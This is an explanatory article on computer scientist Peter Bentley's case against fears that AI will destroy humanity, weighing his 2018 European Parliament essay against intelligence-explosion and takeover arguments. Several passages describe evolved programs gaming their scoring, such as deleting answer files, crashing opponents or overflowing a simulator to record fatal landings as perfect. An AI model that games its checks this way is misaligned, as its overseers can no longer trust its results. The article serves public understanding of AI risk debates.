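# Peter Bentley's public case against fears that AI will destroy humanity

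## Who is Peter Bentley, and what were the warnings about AI?

Peter J. Bentley is a British computer scientist at University College London (UCL) and a popular science writer. His research field is evolutionary computation, which solves problems by varying candidate solutions and keeping the best, much as natural selection does. He has told the public and legislators that artificial intelligence (AI) is no threat to human existence. He made this case most fully in a March 2018 essay for the European Parliament, which grew out of a debate in Brussels in October 2017. The fear he was answering made British headlines in late 2014, when the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking each warned that AI could threaten human survival.

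Such a threat is an existential risk: a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In 2014 the best-known people talking about it in connection with AI were not AI researchers. By October 2026 the companies that build the technology were issuing the warnings themselves, as Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, observe. (Both are professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, and they want the public to demand more from these companies than promises of economic growth.)

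### Bentley's career

Bentley studied computer science and AI at the University of Essex and graduated in 1993. He finished a doctorate on evolutionary design in 1996, aged 24, according to Rise of AI's *Prof. Dr. Peter Bentley*, a conference speaker's biography. At UCL he has run the Digital Biology Interest Group, named after his own term for computing that borrows from living things. Bentley (2002), in *Cutting edge*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, described the work, which included fraud detection with the bank Lloyds TSB, a computer "immune system" against hackers and viruses, electronic circuits that evolve directly in silicon, and digital swarms that improvise alongside a musician. He closed by predicting that "truly intelligent computers using digital biology are nearly a reality", so his later calm about AI did not begin as doubt that machines could be intelligent.

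Biographies give him different titles at UCL. Autodesk, the design software company where he is a visiting professor, lists him as "Honorary Professor" in *Peter Bentley* and credits him with more than 300 scientific papers and nine books. The Org's staff directory entry, *Peter Bentley*, lists him as "Honorary Professor and Reader", and "Professor of Digital Biology" also appears elsewhere.

Most readers know Bentley as a popular science writer. His books include *Digital Biology* and *10 Short Lessons in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He was a contributing editor of *WIRED UK* and hosted the Royal Institution's monthly café scientifique. His BBC Science Focus author page, *Dr Peter Bentley*, lists articles on subjects ranging from space elevators and humanoid robots to the energy use of smart meters.

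From 2016 to 2019, Bentley was chief technology officer of Braintree Ltd, a London firm that used AI to clean, merge and analyse datasets for large organisations, according to *Braintree*, its entry in the company directory Craft. He therefore held a senior post in the AI business when he spoke in Brussels and when his essay appeared. That is a reason to check his arguments with some care, but hardly to dismiss them. Braintree's data work was also very different from the machines that Musk and Hawking had in mind.

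Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* also lists Bentley as a member. The foundation is a nonprofit that promotes scientific progress while trying to help humanity survive existential risks, including AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter J. Bentley*, which was online by September 2008, credits him with just over 160 papers and gives an earlier, more junior UCL post. The foundation chooses its advisers broadly. University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation* announces an invitation to a philosopher and names Peter Singer and J.J.C. Smart as fellow members. Bentley's place on the board is weak evidence that he shares the foundation's concern about AI, and it predates the public quarrel by at least six years.

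### How a computer evolves a table

Bentley's arguments about AI draw on his experience of evolving things inside computers. His best-known experiment began in the 1990s, when professional designers told him that a computer could not invent a new design, even for something as simple as a table. He took the table as his test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field that Bentley co-authored, includes this story.

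Bentley and Wakefield (1995), in *The Table*, represented each candidate table as a few boxes, each with a width, height, depth and position. The program started with a population of random arrangements, 100 of them in the first experiment. It scored each one with a fitness function, a formula that measures how well a candidate does what the researcher wants. The full version had six criteria: the right size, the right mass, all boxes joined together, the ability to stand up, a flat top at the right height, and the ability to stay upright with an object at the very edge. The program then chose parents by "roulette wheel" selection, which makes a candidate's chance of being chosen proportional to its fitness. Each child inherited a mixture of its parents' numbers with a few random changes. The program repeated the process with the children and continued for several hundred generations.

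With five boxes and no requirement to carry a load, the results were good but compromised. A large flat top needs big boxes, which conflicts with keeping the mass low, so some tables were too heavy and others had tops on several levels. Once Bentley and Wakefield added the load requirement and allowed 500 generations, the program produced two solutions, one with a very low centre of mass and one with a very wide base. Three boxes mostly produced tables that tipped over, because random starting arrangements seldom had three boxes stacked on top of each other. Ten boxes produced tables with useless parts. When the researchers built in mirror symmetry, the program's designs included the ordinary four-legged table, although it had been given no information about legs.

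The people in this experiment supplied the building blocks and the scoring, and left the design to the process. Explaining the method in the science magazine *Catalyst*, Bentley (2009) wrote of his evolving designs that "I have no idea exactly what it will become." Some surprises are unwelcome. The easiest way to make a table lighter was to shrink its boxes until they no longer touched, so Bentley and Wakefield heavily penalised designs in separate pieces. Lehman and colleagues describe many similar cases. In one, Karl Sims, a pioneer of simulated creatures, rewarded his creatures for average speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve legs or slither. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. In another, a program meant to repair faulty software got a perfect score after one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers. In each case, the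 process optimised what the researchers had measured, which was slightly different from what they wanted. They could usually correct the formula and run the experiment again.

### The terms of the debate

Evolved tables are a product of narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small range of tasks. Max Bramer, who chaired the AI specialist group of BCS, a British professional body for computing, gives the everyday example of a supermarket camera that reads his number plate, checks whether he has paid for parking and, if not, sends him a fine. He adds that AI researchers tend to stop calling something AI once it works, so the term is left for problems that remain unsolved.

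Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In 2014, newspapers mostly wrote of "full" or "true" AI and used the terms loosely. One news agency took it to mean a machine that could pass for a human or think creatively, which is a less demanding standard than AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks.

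AGI is supposed to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, also called the singularity, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Suppose a machine needs a year to design a better version of itself, the new version needs six months, the next needs three, and so on. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, never exceeds two years, however many versions there are. Real machines would reach physical limits well before that, but a great deal could change first. However, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intervals may grow instead, and then there is no explosion. Much of the dispute is about whether the intervals are more likely to shrink or grow.

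### What Musk and Hawking said

Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave his warning on 24 October 2014 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* describes the occasion as a centenary party for the aeronautics department. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), an audience member asked him about AI, and he replied that if he had to guess at humanity's "biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. In a remark that was widely repeated, he then said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it does not work out.

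Musk's argument was slight. He claimed that the builders of a very capable machine will overestimate their control over it, and he supported this only with a comparison. *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the argument more fully. Musk had recommended the book on Twitter that August, commenting that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Live Science notes that he had also joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain, and that he had told the broadcaster CNBC he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on".

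Hawking, who had motor neurone disease and talked through a computer, spoke to the BBC at the beginning of December. AI came up because his computer had just been upgraded. According to The Conversation, the new software modelled his past choice of words to predict the next one, a task on which later chatbots also train. Hawking said that such primitive AI had proved very useful, but that the development of full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

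Hawking gave a reason, which Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* quotes at more length than most of the press did. He said a full AI would begin to develop without human help, redesigning itself "at an ever increasing rate". People, limited by "slow biological evolution", could not keep up and "would be superseded". This argument, known as the intelligence explosion, assumes that a machine as able as its designers could take over the designing, and that each round would go faster than the one before. It does not show that people would die out, because a species can be outsmarted without going extinct. The quoted remarks do not explain why a superior machine would harm people, and neither does Musk's comparison of AI to a demon, which assumes malice from the start.

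Bentley was already familiar with the contrast between slow biology and fast machines. In 2009 he had written that a computer can run through the whole evolutionary history of an artificial organism in seconds. But his experiments improved only the table. The program that evolved it did not change during a run, whereas the machine Hawking described modifies itself.

### The first replies

Experts did not all agree with either man. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 6 December report for the news agency AFP, Ingham and Mollard (2014) found that some took the threat seriously, even if it was distant, while others thought it overblown.

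Much of the disagreement was about timing. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was many decades away and did not expect it in his lifetime, because robots lacked the common sense to cope with noisy, cluttered places. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford had pointed out that forecasts of AI within 15 to 25 years had been common since the field's founding conference in 1956, and that none had come true. That record is a reason to distrust any predicted date, including a late one. Bostrom also told AFP that the danger was not immediate, but he still expected machines to surpass people eventually, with "significant existential risks" in the transition. Someone could therefore accept Cohn's timeline and still agree with Hawking about where AI would eventually lead.

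Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher and philosopher in Paris, objected to the warning itself. Hawking had predicted a technology that would develop separately from humans, and Ganascia said there was "no data to back this opinion". He was right that there was no data, but there could hardly have been any, since nobody had built such a machine. The warning has to be judged as an argument, and two of the other sceptics treated it as one. Mathieu Lafourcade, a language specialist at Montpellier, remarked that chess programs already beat people without being more intelligent than them, so being better at one task, or even many, may not amount to the general ability Hawking's warning depends on. Allan Tucker of Brunel University thought the largest obstacle was motivation. Evolution has given humans a drive to survive, which he considered key to AI and very difficult to build into a machine.

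Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, sided with Hawking. She argued that as machines outperform people at one thing after another, people will gradually hand over responsibility for human life. Her argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

Other British academics joined the debate. Imperial College London put forward Murray Shanahan, one of its professors, with a short introduction to AI, and described him as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook". Bramer's view was closer to Musk's and Hawking's. He thought Musk was "surely right" that specialists would be no more able to control AI than to close down the internet, and that Hawking's warning was extreme for the moment but worth hearing while there was still some chance of acting on it. Bramer was no AI enthusiast, and also predicted that driverless cars would be abandoned within ten years, as airships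 had been.

Most of Bramer's reply concerned machines that already existed or soon would. Systems that learn from data are hard to inspect and are bound to be wrong in some cases. Those that keep learning can change from one moment to the next, so engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure to study it. Some errors, such as sending an unwanted discount voucher, are harmless, but a wrongly refused loan can ruin someone, and a false match on a list of suspected terrorists is worse. Bramer asked who would be responsible if an armed drone mistook a group of civilians for enemies, and wondered whether it would be the researcher who had published the algorithm thirty years earlier.

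## What has Bentley told the public about fears of AI?

Bentley was late to join the argument that Hawking and Musk had started. He is known to have addressed the fear of extinction twice, in the Brussels debate of October 2017 and in the essay he wrote after it. His other public statements about AI cover what it can do, where it fails and how people misuse it.

### The record from 2016 to the present

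In *Artificial Intelligence - Friend or Foe? PART 2*, published in July 2016, Inside Science asked Bentley whether the world was on the brink of an AI revolution. Four months earlier, Google's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Bentley played down the victory, saying that games have precise rules, so winning one is "a neat trick", whereas "real intelligence is about surviving in a horrible, complicated, messy world". He was more impressed by computers' creativity. He said they were already composing music and making art, and some of the results made him wish he had thought of them himself. The interview did not cover extinction, but two years later he repeated the idea that organisms have intelligence in order to survive in the first of his three laws of AI.

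The Brussels debate took place at the European Parliament on 19 October 2017. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal member of the Parliament, had asked its technology assessment panel for an event on whether optimism about AI is rational. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened with a lecture on how human life has improved, and four speakers followed. Boucher and Lawrie (2017) summarised their positions for the organisers in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* Bentley held that AI handles particular jobs well but will "never" have the kind of general intelligence that could seriously endanger humanity. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, wanted people to think hard about how to shape AI to get the most benefit and limit the problems. Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, argued that the chance of very bad outcomes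 may be small and is poorly understood, but that they are serious enough to demand attention. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, preferred to talk about managing risk instead of optimism and pessimism, and called for international cooperation and a global code of ethics.

All four then wrote up their views. Boucher (2018) explains in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* that they were free to argue on their own terms and in their own style. The European Parliament published the collection, *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, on 26 March 2018. The Spanish edition is *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018). In his contribution, Bentley answers three "myths" about superintelligence, each with one of his laws: that intelligence arises only from challenges, that it needs the right structure, and that it needs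 exhaustive testing.

Bentley is a little less absolute in the essay than in the organisers' account of the debate. He maintains that there will be no runaway AI and no singularity, but he also argues that even a superintelligence would have no evident wish to hurt anyone. He would not need this second argument if he were certain that general intelligence will never arrive. The organisers may have shortened a longer answer to "never".

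Bentley does not appear to have replied directly to Hawking or Musk, and the essay does not discuss them by name. He cites a 2015 *Huffington Post* article by James Barrat, about why Hawking and Bill Gates were terrified of AI, for the story of an AI that starts small, escapes control and leaves humanity fighting for survival. He cites *Here Be Dragons*, a book by Häggström, who had sat on the same panel, for the claim that an AI might "get loose" and become superintelligent.

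Two popular books followed. Bentley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the American edition of *10 Short Lessons in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, introduced the field to non-scientists. The subjects include how computers handle language and unpredictable surroundings, and none of the lesson titles that Bentley chose refers to a threat to humanity. Bentley (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Byte-sized Chunks*, covers the history of AI from the 1950s to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released 19 months earlier. The publisher's description, on NetGalley's *Artificial Intelligence in Byte-sized Chunks* (2024), warns that "in the wrong hands" AI can produce fake images and information that damage societies. It also advertises AIs with "more neurons than the human brain", an odd boast for a book by Bentley, who in 2018 had listed the belief that more neurons make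 a machine cleverer among his myths. (The publisher was probably counting connections, which are far more numerous than neurons in both brains and software.)

Bentley mostly writes short pieces on everyday technology for BBC Science Focus. Recent titles on his page there include one on how to spot a deepfake and another on why AI struggles to identify traffic lights. The only one introduced with Musk's name is about Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and its introduction suggests that merging people with AI "might not be such a crazy idea". Another answers a reader who asked how close we are to mass-producing humanoid robots. The Science Focus article *The real reason big tech broke the promise of humanoid robots*, written after ChatGPT appeared, says this is "well beyond the horizon".

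There is no sign that Bentley has changed or restated his view on extinction since ChatGPT was released. His attention to fake images in 2024 does not mark a change of view, since he was already worried in 2018 about what AI was doing to the news.

### Gears, springs and killer robots

Throughout his essay, Bentley divides AI into the real and the fictional. Fictional AI is the general superintelligence that kills everyone. He writes that research scientists tend to work on real AI, which consists of hundreds of kinds of specialised software, such as the voice assistants Siri and Echo, the fraud detectors inside banks and the number-plate readers that police use. He compares these programs to the gears and springs of a mechanical device. If a gear breaks, the product may fail, but the gear cannot turn into a killer robot, and he argues that software inside a product likewise cannot turn into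 a malicious AI.

The comparison to a gear suits a number-plate reader better than it suits Bentley's own research. A gear does what its maker cut it to do, but Bentley had written that he did not know what his evolving designs would become. Later in the essay he describes most practical AI as unpredictable because it is complex, often uses randomness and receives data that nobody can foresee. Unpredictable software need not be malicious, but it can still do something other than what its maker wanted, as Karl Sims's toppling creatures did.

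A larger problem with the word "fiction" is that general AI was fictional in 2018 in the sense that nobody had built it, which is true of every technology before its invention. Hawking and Musk were talking about machines that did not yet exist, so listing the machines that did exist doesn't answer them. Bentley needs to explain why such machines will never be built, and the three laws are his attempt to do so.

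He has a fair point about the press. Ingham and Mollard began their report on Hawking's warning with the murderous computer HAL 9000, the rebellious humanoids of *I, Robot* and the Terminator. Readers could easily conclude from this that the worry was about robots that resented humans. Hawking's actual argument was about machines that redesign themselves, which can be explained without referring to films.

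Bentley also writes that hundreds of AI companies exist and thousands of researchers study AI only because they hope to help people and improve lives. He cites an article in a magazine run by Intel, which sells chips to those companies. Even if he is right about the researchers, they do not decide how customers use their products, and Brundage, in the same collection, points out that AI has countless possible malicious uses.

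### Do the people who build AI go unheard?

Bentley starts the essay by complaining that opinions on AI from laypeople, politicians, philosophers, entrepreneurs and interest groups seldom include the views of the computer scientists and engineers who spend their days building and testing it. He presents himself as one of them and his view as balanced and informed.

Yorick Wilks, a veteran researcher on computers and language, made a similar complaint in a lecture the following year. Wilks (2019) advised anyone reading an alarming article to ask first whether the author knew the technology or had any hands-on experience of it. Authors without it might predict the future no better than H.G. Wells and Jules Verne, "who were often wrong, though sometimes right". But he thought that some outsiders, such as the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett, had helped the subject by questioning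 its methods.

The most famous people who warned about AI in 2014 did not build it, but journalists also interviewed people who did. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. He expected full AI within a few decades and was betting that it would be a force for good, though he said nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. AFP had interviewed several computer scientists, most of them sceptical. Chris Bishop, the director of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, told the press that he "completely disagreed" with Musk and Hawking, and India's Deccan Herald carried his remarks. His worry was similar to Bentley's, that a one-sided, emotive picture of AI could lead people to reject the good in it along with the bad. But he objected mainly on timing, because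 he thought any existential threat must be decades away.

The complaint also implies that AI researchers would tell the public there was nothing to fear, but surveys do not support this. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a poll of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person this century, although they found it hard to predict when. In the 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Bentley himself cites, the median researcher thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones but gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Brundage read the evidence as showing that experts disagree widely, with some sure that AI will be extremely beneficial and others expecting it to be extremely harmful.

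In 2023 some of the most eminent builders of AI warned about it themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, left Google in May and began to talk publicly about the dangers. Later that month he signed a short statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with him, also signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

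Not all their colleagues agreed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Geoffrey Hinton quits google over risks posed by AI*, Duc Pham, a professor of engineering at Birmingham, suggested that some of the talk of danger was hype. He compared generative AI to nuclear power, saying the risk comes from how people use it. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* (2023) argues that AI companies have commercial reasons to manufacture fear. That is a good reason to be wary of their chief executives, but it doesn't explain Hinton's warnings well, because he had just given up his job at one of the companies.

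Hinton and Bengio could still be wrong, because knowing how to build a neural network does not make someone good at predicting what society will do with it. As Boucher wrote when announcing the collection, "no discipline has a monopoly on wisdom". But Bentley can no longer attribute the fear to people who do not understand the technology.

### Claude Shannon's robot

Bentley's most persuasive material is historical. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a pioneer of AI, told the makers of an American television documentary, *The Thinking Machine*, that he expected something not far from the robots of science fiction to come out of the laboratory in ten or fifteen years. Bentley takes this to mean machines that would walk, talk and think by the mid-1970s. Four decades after that deadline, he writes in the essay, we can barely make a robot walk. (This was harsh even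 at the time. Boston Dynamics had released a film of its Atlas robot doing a backflip four months earlier.)

In a survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years. Bentley says this sounds familiar and will prove just as inaccurate as earlier predictions.

Shannon was wrong, and he was not alone. He expected a particular result within fifteen years, and by 1976 it clearly had not happened. The survey's forecast of a 50% chance within 45 years is much harder to disprove. If we assume for simplicity that the chance is the same every year, the probability that such an AI arrives within the first ten years is 1 − 0.5^(10/45), or about 14%. A decade without one is therefore what we should expect if the survey is right, so it is not evidence against the survey.

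Forecasts can also be too cautious. Bentley's 2016 interview was about such a case, in which experts had thought a computer victory over a top Go player was still years away. If predictions about AI are nearly always wrong, as he claims, then we should be less sure about when general AI will come, and less sure that it is far off. It is hard to see why the reader should discount the forecasts of Shannon and a few hundred researchers but not Bentley's own. In 2002 he expected truly intelligent computers soon, and in 2018 he predicted that there would be no singularity.

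Grace and her colleagues have since repeated their survey on a larger scale. The 2,778 researchers they asked in 2023 gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, about 14 years earlier than in the survey Bentley dismissed. Forecasts like Shannon's are usually pushed back as their deadlines approach, but this one moved earlier. The new date could still be wrong, since ChatGPT may have made researchers too optimistic, as earlier successes did to their predecessors.

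Bentley made the same historical argument about humanoid robots. He recalled in Science Focus that much of the car industry predicted in 2012 that fully autonomous vehicles would be ready by 2020, spent billions and then almost entirely gave up. Humanoid robots are even more complicated, so he expected them to disappoint too. He was right that the industry missed the 2020 deadline and that many carmakers gave up. However, the Google project whose long road tests he had described in 2018 became Waymo, which now runs a commercial driverless taxi service in several American cities.

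### How hype might lead to an AI winter

Bentley thinks exaggeration does practical harm. Big claims attract publicity, which brings in investment and new regulations. When AI fails to live up to the claims, the investment stops, the regulations stifle innovation and "AI" becomes a dirty word. This leads to another AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest that destroys progress.

AI has had such winters, notably in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s, and disappointed funders played a large part in both. Regulation is a more doubtful cause, because governments had hardly regulated AI before either winter. Bentley also treats two kinds of exaggeration as one. The promises that preceded the earlier winters were about how useful AI would soon be, whereas Hawking and Musk were warning people about it, and warnings that a technology might end the world do not normally attract investors.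 They could do so, however, if The Conversation's writer is right that such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. By 2026, as Mittelstadt and Wachter observe, AI companies were combining them with promises of economic growth.

Since 2018 the first steps of Bentley's sequence have happened on a scale he can hardly have expected. The claims have grown, investment has boomed, and the European Union adopted a general law on AI in 2024, but the winter has not followed so far. In Bentley's account, a winter comes when the technology itself disappoints, and AI in 2026 does far more than it did when he wrote. A fall in AI companies' share prices would not be enough, since investors can overpay for a technology that works, as they did for internet companies in the late 1990s. Even a real winter would mainly show that progress was slower than investors had hoped, and research resumed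 after both earlier winters.

### What Bentley wants governments to do

Bentley wants regulation aimed at the AI that already exists, with safety rules and certification for each safety-critical use. He asks where the new road tests are for driverless cars, and the new driving tests for their owners, who may have to take back control at short notice. He suggests a standard signal on cars to tell pedestrians that the vehicle has detected them and they can cross. He also wants rules to stop AI-targeted news services from polarising the population. An AI that keeps learning after it passes its test would have to keep retaking it, much as a human pilot does. He argues that scaremongering distracts from these measures, and that the distraction could lead to deaths.

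Giménez Barbat welcomed the essay in her foreword to the collection. In February 2017 the Parliament had adopted recommendations on civil law for robots, which introduced many members to ideas such as "electronic personality", and she thought it essential not to legislate on problems that do not exist. She blamed people's excessive fears of new technology on an ancestral tendency to pessimism. Like Bentley, she treated the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence as a widespread myth. She put more weight on the laws that Parliament should avoid than on the many laws Bentley was asking for.

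The usual reply to the argument from distraction is that governments can deal with present and future risks at once. Max Bramer's reply to Hawking in 2014 took both seriously. Bentley gives no example of a safety rule delayed because officials were worried about superintelligence. Attention is limited, so the danger he describes is possible, but some work addresses both kinds of risk. Better methods for testing an AI before release would help with driverless cars and with much more capable systems.

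His scheme also depends on knowing what each AI is for. An examiner can certify a braking system because it has one job and a fairly clear standard of success. A chatbot that writes software, gives medical advice and drafts legal letters has no single job to certify, and its makers cannot predict everything customers will ask of it. The European law of 2024 therefore sets requirements for particular high-risk uses, much as Bentley recommended, and places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that could pose risks across society.

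## Could an AI make itself superintelligent, and would it harm us?

Bentley argues against an intelligence explosion with his first law of AI, that intelligence arises only from challenges. If he is right, an AI without new challenges will stay about as clever as its makers left it. He adds that even a superintelligence would have no wish to hurt anyone. This claim could be true even if the first law were false.

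### Why Bentley expects no runaway AI

The idea that Bentley rejects is much older than Hawking's warning. The statistician I. J. Good stated it in 1965, in a passage reproduced in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it "could design even better machines" and would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

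Bentley's reply, in his essay for a collection written with colleagues, starts from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computers and robots. He argues that intelligence is useful only when an organism's problems are varied and unpredictable, and that it evolves only when the organism's future depends on solving them. Most problems in nature don't require a brain, so few organisms have one, and fewer have a complex one. Bentley thinks the same holds for software. To turn a simple AI into a general one, its makers would have to give it increasingly hard and varied challenges, develop new algorithms to meet them and keep the ones that work. Without new challenges and a reward for success, he writes, AIs will not gain a single IQ point.

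Bentley's example is the number-plate reader that police use. Even if engineers let it modify itself, it would still face only number plates, and once it could read them well, any further intelligence would be a waste of time and effort. He concludes that no AI will escape control by developing itself, and that an AI will become only as intelligent as people encourage or force it to be.

He is right about the number-plate reader. Selection produces what it rewards, and the program that evolved tables in 1995 did not go on to design chairs. But the fear is about a different kind of system. Good's machine can already design machines, and an AI given the task of designing better AI still faces a challenge after each success.

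### Who sets the challenges?

Bentley argues that intelligence needs challenges, and concludes that AI will go only as far as people push it. This follows only if people are the sole source of AI's challenges. Our own ancestors' challenges came instead from rivals, predators and prey that were evolving too.

Researchers in Bentley's field had used this effect long before he wrote. In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. The best human design for lists of 16 numbers needed 60 comparisons. Hillis's program first got down to 65. He then wrote rules that let the test lists evolve too, rewarding them for exposing errors in the networks. This produced difficult tests that he did not have to think of himself, and the program reached 61 comparisons.

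A more famous case came in December 2017, between the Brussels debate and the publication of Bentley's essay. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games to study. AlphaZero started with random moves, played against itself and adjusted its neural network according to the results, so its opponent became harder to beat as it improved. Within four hours, on thousands of specialised chips, it was playing better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

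Bentley could fairly reply that AlphaZero learned only board games, which people had chosen for it. In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, Häggström (2021) also saw little reason for concern in AlphaZero. He thought language mattered more, because people control the world largely through what they say and write. But he doubted that an AI needs every human ability before it can start improving itself. His example was an AI that became superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze, apparently without learning that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. He knew of no clear argument that larger tasks must be different.

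In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues applied self-play to a language model. The same model wrote short programming problems and tried to solve them. Some problems supplied a program and an input and asked for the output, while others asked for the missing input or the program itself. A computer ran the code to check each answer, so no human had to mark it. The model earned one reward for each correct solution and another for setting good problems. The second reward was 1 minus the fraction of attempts that solved the problem, or zero if none did, so a problem solved in two attempts out of eight earned 0.75. This pushed the model to write problems it could only just solve, which became harder as it improved.

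People wrote none of the practice problems. A version that was small by the standards of 2025 gained about ten percentage points on average across tests of coding and mathematics, and one twice its size gained about 13. Both gained more in mathematics than in coding, although they had practised only coding. So a machine can generate its own challenges, and practising on them can also make it better at other kinds of problems.

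People still built the checker and chose a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The method also depends on quick, reliable checking, which is possible for a computer program but not for a new cancer drug. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, makes a stronger argument along these lines than Bentley does. It treats an AI as an agent that updates its beliefs from data by the rules of probability. Such an agent can rewrite itself to calculate better, but this gives it no new facts about the world. The paper concludes that fear of superintelligence is misplaced and that policymakers should concentrate on data access and storage.

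An AI that only thought about itself would indeed run into this limit. It is hard to know how soon, because people have collected far more data than they understand, and an AI with access to the internet or a laboratory can collect more.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Even if all challenges had to come from people, the first law would offer little protection. Bentley wrote that AI will become as intelligent as we push it to be, and several of the world's richest companies are now pushing as hard as they can. They also use AI to help set the challenges and check the answers. Developers report using current systems to generate training data and to write the software that runs evaluations, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

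The think tank describes these as early signs that AI is accelerating parts of research, but this need not make research as a whole much faster. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Writing code is just one part of the work, and researchers also wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

An intelligence explosion would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner, again and again, so merely doubling the speed of progress would not be enough. In Brussels, Bentley argued from experience that a new algorithm improves quickly at first and then hits diminishing returns. That is often true of a single algorithm, but researchers keep finding new ones, and AI may help them do so. In his chapter of the 2018 collection, Häggström treats it as an open question whether the returns to self-improvement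 mostly rise or fall.

People still choose the goals, buy the chips and decide what to train, so none of this is a runaway AI. But Bentley expected people to do all the work of improving AI, and developers already give some of that work to AI.

### Cats, dogs and tiger cubs

Bentley sees "no evidence" that a superintelligence, if one did arrive, would "ever wish to harm us", in the English wording that Häggström quotes. He suspects that people expect violence from AI because humans are violent, whereas an AI would not have a human mind. He expects AIs to evolve alongside us and to suit our needs, as crops, livestock and pets have done through breeding, and he points out that our cats and dogs are not planning to kill everyone. In his view, a more advanced AI would fit so closely into human society that it would no more want to kill us than to kill itself.

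This argument has some merit. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred foxes for tameness alone, and within ten generations some of the cubs wagged their tails at people. AI companies do something similar when they train a chatbot to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

However, the fox breeders were much cleverer than the foxes, kept them in cages and decided which of them would have young, whereas a superintelligence would be cleverer than its breeders. Geoffrey Hinton prefers to compare AI to a "cute tiger cub". He thinks you should worry unless you can be very sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up (Fortune, 2025). He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. His comparison also has a weakness, because computers did not inherit a predator's instincts as tigers did.

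The comparison with pets looks different if people are the pets. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, reportedly said that if we are lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we should not want this even from a kind superintelligence. He draws on a tradition in political philosophy in which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, however kindly that power is used. A well-treated dog still depends on its owner's goodwill. Bentley could be right that a superintelligence would not want to kill us, and people could still lose control of their future for good, which many would count as an existential catastrophe. (Livestock make the comparison worse, since farmers do not need to dislike chickens to kill them.)

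### When programs meet the wrong goal

Bentley also assumes that if people breed AI to suit their needs, it will suit them. In the same month as his essay, he, Lehman and many colleagues released the collection of anecdotes, which includes more troubling cases than Karl Sims's toppling creatures.

In one story, students wrote programs to play a version of noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One evolved player won by placing its mark so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed. In another, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands, and rewarded it for keeping the force on the aircraft low. Some of the programs got perfect scores for landings that would have been fatal, because they applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero.

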